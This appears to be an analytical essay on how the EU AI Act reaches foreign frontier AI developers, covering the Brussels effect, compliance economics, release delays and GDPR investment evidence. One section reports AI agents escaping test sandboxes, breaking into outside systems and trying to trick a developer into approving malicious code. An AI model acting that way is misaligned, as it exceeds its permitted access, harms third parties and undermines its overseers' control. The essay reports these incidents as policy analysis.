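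Whether the Act covers the internal model depends largely on what the company does with it. If the model screens European customers' accounts for misuse, it affects their rights and may be essential to the service, so it fits the guidelines' example. A model that only runs experiments in California is almost certainly outside the Act. A model that writes most of the code for a product sold in Europe is harder to classify. The developer can argue that human programmers could do the work, though this becomes less convincing as the company relies more on the model.

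Whether a successor counts as a new model depends on how the developer made it, not on its name or version number. If the developer further trained the model already on sale, the successor is the same model, according to Orrick's account of the guidelines, and the duties continue. If it comes from a new pre-training run, it is a new model that nobody has placed on the market. The developer probably has to notify the Commission when it expects to pass the threshold and plans to sell the model in the EU. If it has no such plan, the model is in the same position as a purely internal one. Outsiders often can't tell which case applies, because developers don't always disclose which of their models share a pre-training run.

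A developer that publishes open weights can fall under the rules even if it has no European customers or staff, because the guidelines, as Bird & Bird report, count uploading a model to a public repository for direct download as placing it on the market. A developer can try to exclude the EU in its licence. Meta did so in part with Llama 4 in 2025, when it withheld the rights to its multimodal models from people and companies based in the EU but let Europeans use products built on them. If the original developer has clearly excluded the EU, the guidelines treat a company that builds the model into a product for sale there as the provider, though that company may know little about how the model was trained. No one can recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

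### The escapes of summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, had escaped an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test. They broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. At the end of the month Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered three organisations' systems without permission, also during cybersecurity tests. According to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, a configuration error at a testing partner had given the Anthropic models real internet access in what should have been a simulation. Both companies briefed the Commission before going public, according to Commission officials cited in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

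Tests by outsiders can go wrong too. Wright (2026), in *AI Round-Up*, describes late-July evaluations at the UK government's AI Security Institute in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to trick a real software developer into approving malicious code.

The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information, and by December 2026 it was planning formal proceedings, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission's power to act is in dispute. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks the Act plainly excludes development and testing, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which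 relays the positions from Euronews. He also thinks that the Act's drafters never envisaged agents escaping from tests, and that it is a stretch to say a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes.

An anonymous Commission official accepted part of this, saying, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." But the official argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has EU customers. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

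The comparison explains why Europeans should care about a test in California, but it doesn't give the EU a legal basis for regulating that test. International law may allow the EU to regulate foreign conduct that has substantial effects in its territory, but Article 2(1) of the AI Act contains no general rule about effects. It covers models only when they are placed on the EU market. Its rule on output used in the EU applies to AI systems, not models, and it would be odd to describe a break-in as output that someone uses.

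The Commission has a better argument if the escaped models, or others from the same pre-training run, were already on sale in the EU when the tests took place. The tests would then not be pre-release, and the duty to assess and mitigate risks would apply directly. Anthropic said the models involved were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. The Commission would need to establish when each became available in the EU and whether the internal model came from the same run as a commercial one.

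People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On that theory, the company's poor preparation would be the violation, and the break-in would be evidence of it. This fits Article 55 more closely than the laboratory comparison does, but it still applies only if the Act covers the model.

Another difficulty is that the incidents happened before the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. The model duties had applied since August 2025, so a breach was legally possible, but the companies can object to fines for conduct that predates the power to impose them. The Commission would have a stronger case if it found that the same weaknesses persisted after that power took effect.

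### Structuring development to avoid the rules

A company can avoid the rules without openly breaking them. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) classifies strategies of "avoision", conduct on the border between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. It sorts them by whether a company tries to stay out of the Act's scope, qualify for an exemption, or avoid a category with stricter duties.

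A company could try to stay out of scope by running a system abroad and sending only its results to Europe. To prevent this, the Act covers foreign systems whose output is intended for use in the EU, as recital 22 explains. This rule is more useful against a foreign service that ranks European job applicants than against a frontier developer, because it applies only to systems, and the duties for models still depend on the model being placed on the EU market.

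A company that earns money from a model would have a weak case for calling it a research project, because the exemption requires research to be the "sole purpose". It would have a better chance of avoiding the rules if it kept the model in testing permanently, for example by giving it to hundreds of its own engineers and describing their daily work as evaluation. Pistillo's reading deals with this fairly well, because the exemption for testing ends once the system is in service, and regular use for ordinary work looks like putting it into service. But the Commission could act only if it learned of the practice and some of the use was in the EU.

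A developer could also try to stay below the computing threshold by dividing the work. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe the threshold as cumulative, so training in stages doesn't help. Using a subsidiary doesn't help either, because work on the original provider's behalf counts towards the same model. If the parent company uses 0.9 × 10^25 operations and the subsidiary adds 0.25 × 10^25, the total of 1.15 × 10^25 puts the model over the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold.

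The Act constrains a developer much less if it keeps its most capable model in the United States and sells Europeans a weaker one from a separate training run. The developer has to meet every duty that applies to the weaker model, but its risk assessment for that model need not cover the more capable one.

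## Access to the market as a means of making foreign developers comply

The EU's power over foreign developers depends on the revenue they can earn in Europe. The EU has no police powers in California and hosts few of the world's AI chips, so the most it can do to a company that disobeys is fine it and stop its sales in Europe. A developer can escape some of the AI Act's duties by selling Europeans only a weaker model, but it then gives up what its best model would have earned there.

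### Bradford's five conditions

The legal scholar Anu Bradford, who named the Brussels effect, argued in *The Brussels Effect* (2012) that the EU exports its standards without help from international institutions or other governments. She developed the argument in a 2020 book of the same title. Patrin (2021), in *Anu Bradford, The Brussels Effect*, recalls travelling regularly to Japan as a consultant to brief manufacturers on new European laws. The laws did not govern what the manufacturers sold in Japan, but the companies wanted to keep selling in Europe.

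The Brussels effect is de facto when a firm adopts the European standard worldwide to avoid running several versions of its product. It becomes de jure when a foreign government writes a similar rule into its own law, sometimes because local exporters that already comply ask for it.

*The European Union in a globalised world* (Bradford, 2021) sets out five conditions that must all hold. The jurisdiction needs a large consumer market, institutions able to regulate it, and the political will to make strict rules. The rules must apply to something that can't move away, such as consumers, and firms must find it costly to run one product for the EU and another for everyone else.

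The EU is a large market of about 450 million people, but it is hard to establish how much of a developer's revenue comes from it. OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to publish this figure. Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned 29% of its 2024 revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and Meta earned 23% in Europe, but such figures can mislead because both regions include large countries outside the EU. Apple's "Europe" segment, which also covers India, the Middle East and Africa, brings in about a quarter of its sales, but in 2024 Apple put the EU's share of its App Store revenue at about 7%.

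*Even Giants* (2022) argues that a large market gives a government little influence without regulatory capacity, which it defines as the ability to formulate, monitor and enforce market rules. The EU has this capacity for AI on paper. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, explains that the AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model with access to its source code, and require a provider to restrict or withdraw it. But the unit that oversees the most advanced models is small, and few outside experts are qualified to test them.

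The AI Act is stricter than most countries' laws on AI models, but it isn't very strict. Developers choose their own limits on acceptable risk under the Code of Practice. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that Europe has no check on models before release. This leniency weakens the standard the EU might export, but it also gives developers less reason to leave.

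Bradford's condition about mobility holds for rules on frontier AI products, but not for rules on how developers train them. She contrasts consumers, who stay where they are, with capital, which can move elsewhere if regulation becomes cumbersome. Like capital, a developer's next training run can move.

### What a developer can confine to Europe

Bradford thinks the difficulty of splitting a product is the most important part of her theory, because it explains why firms sometimes adopt one standard worldwide and sometimes keep several. The obstacle can be legal, as when two global companies can't merge in one country and stay separate in another. It can also be technical, or splitting the product could sacrifice economies of scale. Some firms could split a product cheaply but prefer not to tell customers elsewhere that Europeans get better protection.

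For AI, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) point to "early forking" in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*. If a rule affects a basic feature that the developer settles early, a developer that wants a separate version for the region has to maintain two lines of development from then on. If the rule affects something added at the end, a regional version is cheap to make. The AI Act imposes duties of both kinds.

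| Duty or rule | Can a developer confine it to the EU? |
|---|---|
| Protecting model weights from thieves | No, if the same weights serve every market |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | Hardly, because the results describe the model wherever people use it |
| Publishing a summary of training content | No, because anyone can read it |
| Leaving out works whose owners object | Only by training a second model |
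| Filters and limits on who may use the model | Yes, by the customer's location |
| Reports to the AI Office | Yes |
| An assistant's access to a phone's functions | Yes, by device and region |

Security and testing are therefore good candidates for a Brussels effect, and they matter a great deal for preventing severe harm. Safeguards on use are weaker candidates, because a developer could test its model once, find that it helps with cyberattacks, and restrict that ability only for customers in Europe. An attacker elsewhere could then use the unrestricted version against a European hospital.

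### The developer's choice in figures

A developer can comply worldwide, comply only in the EU, withdraw from the EU, or ignore the rule. All the figures in the following example are illustrative. Let R be its yearly worldwide revenue, e the EU's share of it, and m the margin, meaning the part of each dollar that the developer would lose by giving up the sale. Training costs don't reduce m, because the developer pays them whether or not it sells in Europe. With revenue of $50 billion, an EU share of 15% and a margin of 40%, the profit at stake is

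e × R × m = 0.15 × $50 billion × 0.40 = $3 billion a year.

The maximum fine for breaking the model rules is 3% of worldwide turnover, or $1.5 billion for a developer with a turnover of $50 billion. The same maximum applies if a developer withholds information or access to the model.

Suppose that tests, documents and staff cost F = $200 million a year, and that a separate European version costs another D = $300 million. A single worldwide version avoids D, but it may be slower or less capable than customers elsewhere would like. Let λ be the fraction of non-European profit that the developer loses as a result. That profit is $17 billion, so a separate version is cheaper when

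D < λ × (1 − e) × R × m, or λ > 0.3 / 17 ≈ 1.8%.

If the rule makes the product less than 1.8% less profitable abroad, the developer does better to comply everywhere.

The table shows the yearly cost of each option in billions of dollars, assuming that a developer that ignores the rule has a 50% chance of being caught and pays the maximum fine if caught.

| Option | EU share 15% | EU share 7.5% |
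|---|---|---|
| Comply worldwide, losing 1% of profit elsewhere | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Comply worldwide, losing 5% of profit elsewhere | 1.05 | 1.13 |
| Separate EU version | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Withdraw from the EU | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| Ignore the rule, risking only the fine | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Ignore the rule, risking the fine and a year off the market | 2.25 | 1.50 |

When the EU share halves, the developer has more profit elsewhere to protect, so the point at which a separate version becomes cheaper falls slightly, from 1.8% to 1.6%. The cost of withdrawing halves, but the maximum fine stays the same because it depends on worldwide turnover. In this example the developer would still comply, and would reconsider only if the rule were much more expensive. If compliance cost $2 billion a year, a developer with 15% of its revenue in the EU would pay it rather than lose $3 billion, if it feared removal from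 the market. A developer with 7.5% would leave, because withdrawing would cost it only $1.5 billion.

The Commission's threat to take a model off the market deters developers more than its power to fine them, as long as they believe the Commission would deprive European businesses of a tool they use. Even if the Commission imposed the maximum fine every year, the developer would keep half of its $3 billion. If the chance of being caught were one in four, the expected fine would be about $375 million, almost exactly the cost of the cheapest form of compliance. Adding a year's exclusion would raise the expected loss to $1.1 billion.

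Compliance costs are uncertain. *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담* (송, 2026) reports an estimate of €29,300 a year for each high-risk system. A frontier model needs far more work, including outside evaluation and serious security, but many developers would pay for much of it even without the rules. At these costs, a threat to withdraw over the present rules would not be credible, although a developer might still make one in the hope of changing them.

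### Who signed the Code and who refused

Developers' responses to the Code of Practice broadly fit this calculation. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) named Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha among the first signatories. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 signatories, including all seven of these companies and Anthropic. It also listed xAI, which had signed only one of the three chapters.

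Meta rejected the EU's AI Code of Practice. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the AI Act, and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Euronews, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, 2025).

Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Code's chapter on safety and security. It said it supported AI safety (The Standard, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*) but considered the transparency and copyright rules harmful (Outlook Business, 2025). At least for xAI, then, the rules on catastrophic risk were not the obstacle to signing.

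Signing the EU code of practice is weak evidence that a company is willing to bear costs, because signing has advantages. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, expected signatories to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. Christoph notes that under the Commission's guidelines, companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information. Since the legal duties apply either way, signing is often the easier way to meet them.

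No Chinese developer has signed the voluntary code, though that doesn't prove that any of them is breaking the law. Some Chinese developers publish open weights that Europeans can download. A company with few sales or assets in Europe has little to lose from a fine, so it risks much less than Google would by ignoring the law.

The summaries of training content test compliance more directly, since the Act requires them whether or not a developer signs the Code. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, assessed 39 summaries and counted another 20 as missing. Models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027, so a missing summary isn't always a breach. The summaries also varied in quality. Google covered broad families of models in one document, while Anthropic and Mistral published separate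 summaries that often showed important differences between related models. Still, people outside Europe can read all 39, and large developers had previously published little about their training data.

### Products delayed or withheld

Delaying a European release costs a developer much less than leaving the market. When Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, Europeans could not use it through the web app for another 71 days. In the example above, losing all European profit for 71 days would cost $584 million. But if only a tenth of that profit depends on having the newest model, the delay would cost $58 million and give the company ten weeks to resolve legal concerns.

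The best evidence on delays comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a Centre for the Governance of AI study of 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta did so most often, with about 26% of its releases in the EU.

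GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 EU and UK cases to regulation, mainly data protection law such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), especially as applied to training on personal data. Nine had other main causes, such as too little computing power or missing languages. The UK has similar data protection law, yet the EU had more delays. GovAI thinks this is because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to clarify how it applied to language models. If so, uncertainty about how a rule applies can keep products out as effectively as the rule itself.

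Companies often blame several laws for delays. Euronews (2026) lists the AI Act among the most common explanations, along with data protection law and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which requires the largest platforms to open their products to competitors. GovAI, however, found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any model. Its data end before August 2026, when the Commission could start enforcing the Act's rules for models, so they don't cover what developers have done since.

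TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* describes several of the earlier cases in this table, which shows that most products eventually came.

| Product | First release elsewhere | Rule blamed | Arrival in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Bard | March 2023 | Data protection | July 2023 |
| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | Data protection | March 2025 |
| Google AI Overviews | May 2024 | EU rules in general | Spring 2025, first in eight states |
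| Apple Intelligence | October 2024 | DMA | Spring 2025 |
| Meta Llama 4 | April 2025 | EU rules in general | Only in products built on it |
| Apple Siri AI | September 2026 | DMA | On the Mac only |

Siri AI is the clearest case of 2026. The DMA would require Apple to give rival assistants such as ChatGPT or Claude comparable access to the iPhone, which Apple says would endanger privacy and security. In June, Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* stated that regulators had accepted none of the company's proposals. ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026) reports that each side held the other responsible. Heute's *Apple-KI* says that the Commission found Apple's compromises, such as an isolating layer, insufficient, and cites a Bloomberg journalist who considers late March 2027 the best case for a launch. Punto Informatico's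 *Siri AI* reports that in December 2026 Europeans could still use the assistant only on a Mac.

Schick (2026), in *Darum kommt die neue Apple-KI nicht nach Europa*, explains that Apple could release Siri AI on the Mac in the EU because the Mac's operating system is not among those that the DMA requires companies to open. The AI Act doesn't distinguish between Macs and iPhones, so it can't be why Apple withheld the assistant from the iPhone but not the Mac. Apple also launched the assistant in the UK, according to ITPro's *Apple launches 'privacy-first' AI upgrade to Siri*, so the company can evidently divide this product by country as well as by device.

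Google responded differently from Apple to a similar demand. In July 2026 the Commission ordered it to open 11 Android features to rival AI services, including tools that let an assistant operate other apps. *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI Without Closing the Door* (Bologa, 2026) reports that Google has appealed, but that its draft terms for access are due in February 2027. Google had more reason than Apple to stay and litigate, because Apple could hold back a feature that Europeans had never had, while Google would have had to remove existing features from millions of phones or withdraw Android.

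Delays to frontier models themselves have become rarer. GovAI found no public release that the four companies delayed or withheld in the EU or UK in the first five months of 2026. Bertuzzi, in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, expects that some advanced models may now arrive a few weeks late while developers complete the paperwork. The main interruption in June 2026 came from the US government, which ordered Anthropic to take two models offline worldwide three days after one of them was publicly released, according to CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026). Even a developer willing to comply with European law can therefore be prevented from selling in Europe by its own government.

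### How the forecast of 2022 has fared

Siegmann and Anderljung published their forecast two years before the EU adopted the AI Act. They adapted Bradford's conditions and judged how strongly each would hold for particular products and requirements in the Commission's draft. They also examined earlier EU law on data protection, product liability and product safety. They mostly expressed their conclusions in words such as "likely" and "a small chance", so the forecast is hard to score precisely.

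"The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence" (2022) predicts a de facto effect, in which companies follow EU rules outside the EU as well, for part of the market. It expects this above all for "high-risk" systems such as medical devices and some software for managing workers. High-risk products made up an estimated 5–15% of the EU's AI market. The paper considers the effect less likely for credit scoring and government applications, where markets are more regional. Nobody can test this central prediction yet, because the AI Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028.

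Siegmann and Anderljung's remarks on what they called foundation models proved more accurate. The Commission's draft had no special rules for these models, but they wrote that legislators might add some, and that developers might want their models to meet EU requirements by default. Legislators did add rules, and most large Western developers signed the Code. But several of them had already published worldwide safety policies, so it is hard to tell how much the EU changed their practices. The training summaries are better evidence of the EU's influence, because the Act requires them.

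They also suspected that much of the DMA would have no strong effect outside Europe, because companies could split their products by region. Apple's handling of Siri AI supports this view, since the company has kept its own arrangement for the rest of the world instead of opening the iPhone everywhere.

### Copying by other states

Siegmann and Anderljung also thought a de jure effect was likely. Governments might copy the EU because they thought its rules were good, because their companies already complied, or because incompatible rules would hinder trade. The EU could also promote its model in international negotiations or make it a condition of trade agreements. Bradford adds that countries with smaller administrations can easily adapt the EU's laws, which are precise, detailed and available in many languages.

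South Korea has come closest. Its AI Basic Act, which parliament passed in December 2024 and took effect in January 2026, sets special duties for "high-impact" uses and requires large foreign companies to appoint a local representative. It also sets safety duties for models above a computing threshold, which the government put at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. But the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

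Brazil's Senate approved a bill in December 2024 that also sorts AI systems by risk and would allow fines of up to 2% of a company's revenue in Brazil, but the lower house had not voted on it a year later. Vietnam's law of December 2025 uses risk categories too. Japan's 2025 law, by contrast, promotes AI and contains no fines, and a Canadian bill on high-impact systems lapsed in January 2025 when parliament's session ended.

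A law that resembles the EU's may have other sources. South Korea already required some foreign internet companies to appoint local representatives for data protection, and companies had used computing thresholds in their own policies. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares American state bills with the EU's law and other approaches. It finds an emerging but imperfect consensus on frontier AI, with disagreement over definitions and scope, and attributes the consensus to governments and companies shaping each other's ideas.

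Critics argued in 2025 and 2026 that the Brussels effect was fading. The EU's share of world output at market exchange rates has fallen from about a quarter in 2008 to less than a fifth, though a weaker euro explains part of the decline. American opposition to European digital rules has made copying them riskier. The EU has also postponed the part of the AI Act that other countries imitated most, so South Korea's rules for high-impact systems took effect almost two years before the EU's equivalent will. Bradford argues that governments copy the EU partly because their citizens see it as a good example, and the delay makes that example less persuasive. Bertuzzi says other jurisdictions are taking a "wait-and-see" approach.

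The argument is stronger for foreign governments than for foreign firms. Developers delayed fewer models in Europe over time, which is hard to explain if the European market had stopped mattering to them. But similar laws elsewhere are unlikely to add much to the pressure the AI Act puts on developers. South Korea's $20,000 fine adds almost nothing to what a frontier developer would lose by disobeying, so for now compliance depends almost entirely on the threat of losing European sales.

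## What happened to investment and firms after digital regulation

Even if foreign developers obey a strict rule to keep their European customers, the EU may lose investment, because investors can back companies elsewhere. The best evidence comes from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which took effect on 25 May 2018. Like the AI Act, it covers foreign companies that serve Europeans and ties its maximum fines to worldwide revenue. Economists have also had time to count the deals and products that followed it.

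### Fewer venture deals

Venture capital funds buy shares in young companies that they hope will grow. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, compared venture capital deals in 24 EU countries and the United States before and after the GDPR took effect. Their method, difference-in-differences, assumes that European deals would otherwise have followed the American trend. Suppose monthly deals rise from 200 to 300 in the United States and from 100 to 111 in Europe. At the American growth rate, Europe would have reached 150, so the estimated loss is 26% even though European deals rose.

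The three economists published a revised study in 2021 as *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, with a different estimate.

| | 2018 working paper | 2021 article |
|---|---|---|
| Source of deals | Crunchbase | Crunchbase and VentureXpert |
| Period | July 2017 to September 2018 | January 2014 to April 2019 |
| Unit of time | Week | Month |
| Change in number of EU deals | −17.6% | −26.1% |

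The article adds a second database, more than three years of deals from before the law took effect, and seven months from after it. Any of these additions could have changed the estimate, and the two headline figures don't show which mattered most. The article's estimate deserves more weight because the working paper had only ten months of data from before the law, too few to tell a seasonal dip from an effect of the law. The working paper's other estimates were also rough. For example, it put the jobs lost at young ventures between 3,604 and 29,819.

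The pattern of losses suggests that the GDPR was at least partly responsible. According to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a release from the journal's publisher, deals fell by about 31% for ventures that depended heavily on data. Consumer-facing companies lost more than those selling to businesses. A comparison with the rest of the world, excluding the United States, gave similar results. However, the losses were larger in the first six months than in the next six, and the data end after that first year.

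Advocates sometimes overstate the result. ITIF's *GDPR Reduced EU VC Investment in Technology 26 Percent* (2025), from an American think tank, states that venture capital investment in European technology firms has fallen by 26% relative to the United States since the GDPR. The 26% in the 2021 article is a decline in the number of deals over less than a year and does not cover the years since. ITIF also reports a total investment gap of $1.21 trillion for 2015 to 2024, but that period begins three years before the law took effect.

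### American investors in European companies

*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) uses deals from 2014 to 2019 and adds a third comparison, between industries that rely heavily on data and industries that don't. This removes the effect of anything that affected all European ventures equally, such as Brexit. In the data-reliant European industries, financing rounds with American investors and no European ones fell by 19.2% relative to the comparison groups. American funds also led fewer rounds and invested alone less often.

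An earlier version of the study, from April 2025 (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), listed Jian Jia but not Yongjang Kyle Seo as an author, and its main comparison was between the EU and the United States. It found that the number of European deals led by American investors fell by 20.63% and the amounts by 13.15%. The two headline figures look similar but measure different things. The newer design is more convincing, but companies in the less exposed industries also hold data on customers and staff, so the GDPR probably affected them too. If it did, the estimate is too low.

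NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), a summary of the earlier version, puts lost American investment at about $1.6 billion a year and reports that the pullback eased over time. It also reports that the share of European deals with both American and European investors rose by 37 percentage points, but the paper itself gives a rise of about 37 percent, which is a much smaller change.

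Two of the economists, Jia and Wagman, had support from the Data Catalyst Institute, which has publicised their findings as evidence against data regulation. This is a reason to check the results against other work, but not to dismiss them.

### The apps that disappeared

The most dramatic estimate comes from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), which tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store every quarter from July 2016 to October 2019. The researchers concluded that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to leave and cut the entry of new ones by 47.2%. The number of apps reaching 10,000 installations within a year fell almost as much as entry did, so the missing apps included some that people would have used. In their model of the market, consumers eventually lose 32% of the benefit they get from apps.

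The study compares the store before and after the law, without a comparison group of apps that the law didn't affect. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that Google was removing old and low-quality apps at the same time. More than 116,000 apps disappeared from the store in one day, almost two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple, which had always removed outdated apps, had no comparable drop in its total number of apps.

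This objection is strong against the claim about departures but weaker against the claim about new apps. Janßen and colleagues show that entry also fell by half on Apple's store, which Google's clean-up can't explain. But Apple had tightened its rules against apps made from templates in 2017, which may account for some of that fall. Their survey of 650 German developers is more direct evidence. One in seven had removed an app because of the GDPR, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. Those answers show that the law had an effect, but they don't suggest that it removed a third of the apps on Google's store.

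### Large suppliers gained ground

Regulation can also change which firms survive. Websites use outside suppliers to sell advertisements, count visitors and host videos, and these suppliers often receive personal data. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, repeatedly visited more than 27,000 sites during 2018 through a connection that made them look like French users. In the week after the GDPR took effect, the number of links between sites and suppliers fell by 15%. Sites tended to keep the largest suppliers, so concentration, a measure of how far a few firms dominate a market, rose by 17%. Google and Facebook accounted for much of the increase.

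Both changes had disappeared by the end of 2018, except in advertising, where sites still used 6% fewer suppliers than before. The study has no clean comparison group, and the use of suppliers had been growing for years, so it can't separate ordinary growth from the effect of sites relaxing once no fines came. The short-run result is more reliable, because three quarters of the fall happened within two days of the deadline. *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* also finds that Google gained market share and that sites not covered by the law cut their suppliers too.

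### Problems of comparison

Sites outside the law's reach also made cuts, which is a problem for every study that uses American firms as a comparison. In a review of the field, *Economic research on privacy regulation*, Johnson (2023) explains that the GDPR covered nearly all of Europe at once and, through the Brussels effect, also changed behaviour elsewhere. If the law also harmed American firms, comparing European firms with them understates its effect. A European recession after May 2018 would have made the comparison overstate the effect, because the recession's damage would have been counted as the law's.

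Enforcement was also weak and uneven. In one survey, most firms said they didn't yet comply when the law took effect, and national authorities differed in resources and strictness. The studies therefore measure the GDPR as regulators applied it in its first years, so their results may not apply to a strictly enforced rule. But uneven enforcement also let researchers compare countries, and several studies found larger effects where firms had described their regulator as strict. This is hard to explain unless the law itself had an effect.

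The GDPR also affected the data that economists use to study it. Adobe's measurement software recorded about 12% less website activity after the law took effect, partly because it no longer recorded users who refused tracking. One study that tried to separate this missing data from the real decline estimated that page views and sales fell by at least 0.5%.

Johnson also describes how foreign websites with few European users cut more suppliers than sites with a mainly European audience. The foreign sites earned little from Europeans' data but risked a fine based on worldwide revenue. The AI Act may likewise make developers with small European sales unusually cautious, if they have something to lose in Europe.

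### Findings that point the other way

Privacy rules can raise demand as well as costs. *Impact of the GDPR on the Global Mobile App Market* examined the most successful apps in Apple's national stores over 26 months, sorting them by the publisher's home country. After the GDPR, the share of non-EU apps in European top charts rose. The study attributes this to the law reassuring buyers, who had trusted foreign publishers less than local ones. The shift was larger for free apps, which tend to collect more data, and largest in the countries most concerned about privacy.

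A rival explanation is that compliance weakened European publishers. The study tested this by looking at European apps elsewhere in the world and found no sign that they had lost ground. But top charts measure rank, not revenue, and European publishers were still the ones losing places at home. A bloc that wants good products for its citizens has more reason to welcome this result than one that wants home-grown companies.

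Some firms gained directly from the GDPR. European start-ups working on privacy and data security attracted 50% more investments per month after its announcement, according to AdExchanger's *Academic Study Shows European Startup Investments Diminished in the Wake of GDPR*, though too few to offset losses elsewhere. Among the studies Johnson reviews, one found no effect on how much news and media sites published, and another found none on the connections between internet networks. In a survey of German firms, 35% said that data protection hampered their innovation and under 5% said that it helped.

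### Where the money went

Money can leave a regulated market, pass to local investors, or never arrive, and the venture studies best fit the last of these. They count new deals, and investors in a young company can rarely sell their shares quickly, so a fund that dislikes a new law mostly reacts by declining further investments.

Comparing Europe with the United States overstates Europe's loss if American funds invested at home instead. Suppose each has 100 deals and the law shifts ten of Europe's to the United States. Europe then has 90 deals and the United States 110, so the comparison shows an 18% fall, although Europe lost only 10% of its deals. If the ten deals never happen anywhere, the comparison correctly shows a 10% fall. Comparing Europe with the rest of the world gives a similar result, which makes a large diversion to the United States less likely, but none of these studies tracked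 where the money went.

The April 2025 version of the paper by Jia and colleagues found no sign that European investors filled the gap. It estimated that their deals in the EU fell by 12.98%, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no change. European investors did lead more of the deals that American funds joined. The lead investor usually does most of the checking and often brings contacts and advice, so a start-up may lose the help of an experienced American backer even when it receives the same money.

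The loss of American money looks small beside Europe's overall shortfall. Jia and colleagues report that venture investment averaged 0.2% of GDP a year in the EU and 0.7% in the United States. For an economy of about $16 trillion, the EU's size in 2018, the difference comes to

(0.7% − 0.2%) × $16 trillion = $80 billion a year.

The $1.6 billion in lost investment from Americans is 2% of that gap. Adding the deals that European investors may have abandoned would raise the share, perhaps considerably, but the gap existed before the GDPR, so it must have other causes too.

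### AI investment in the EU, the United States and China

Mario Draghi's report for the European Commission, *The Future of European Competitiveness* (2024), put AI venture capital in 2023 at $8 billion in the EU, $68 billion in the United States and $15 billion in China. The American lead has grown since. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted $109.1 billion of private AI investment in the United States in 2024, against $9.3 billion in China and $4.5 billion in the United Kingdom. Individual deals now distort these comparisons. OpenAI's funding round of March 2025 was worth up to $40 billion, five times Draghi's 2023 figure for the whole EU. The French developer Mistral AI raised €1.7 billion that September in a round led by the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML.

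Spending on data centres is even more lopsided, and harder to compare. Bank of America estimated China's capital spending on AI in 2025 at $84–98 billion. America's biggest technology companies are spending $670 billion in 2026, partly on sites abroad. The large European figures are mostly pledges. In February 2025 the Commission announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, and France announced €109 billion of mainly private projects, including up to €50 billion from the United Arab Emirates. These sums cover several years and may overlap, and investors can still withdraw. Even so, foreign investors were willing to promise large data centres in the EU six months after the AI Act entered into force.

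### Energy, capital markets and fragmented law

Draghi treated regulation as one of several causes of Europe's lag. He counted around 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks, and he criticised the AI Act for placing extra duties on models above a fixed computing threshold. But he also pointed to a shortage of risk capital, expensive energy and a market still divided by national rules.

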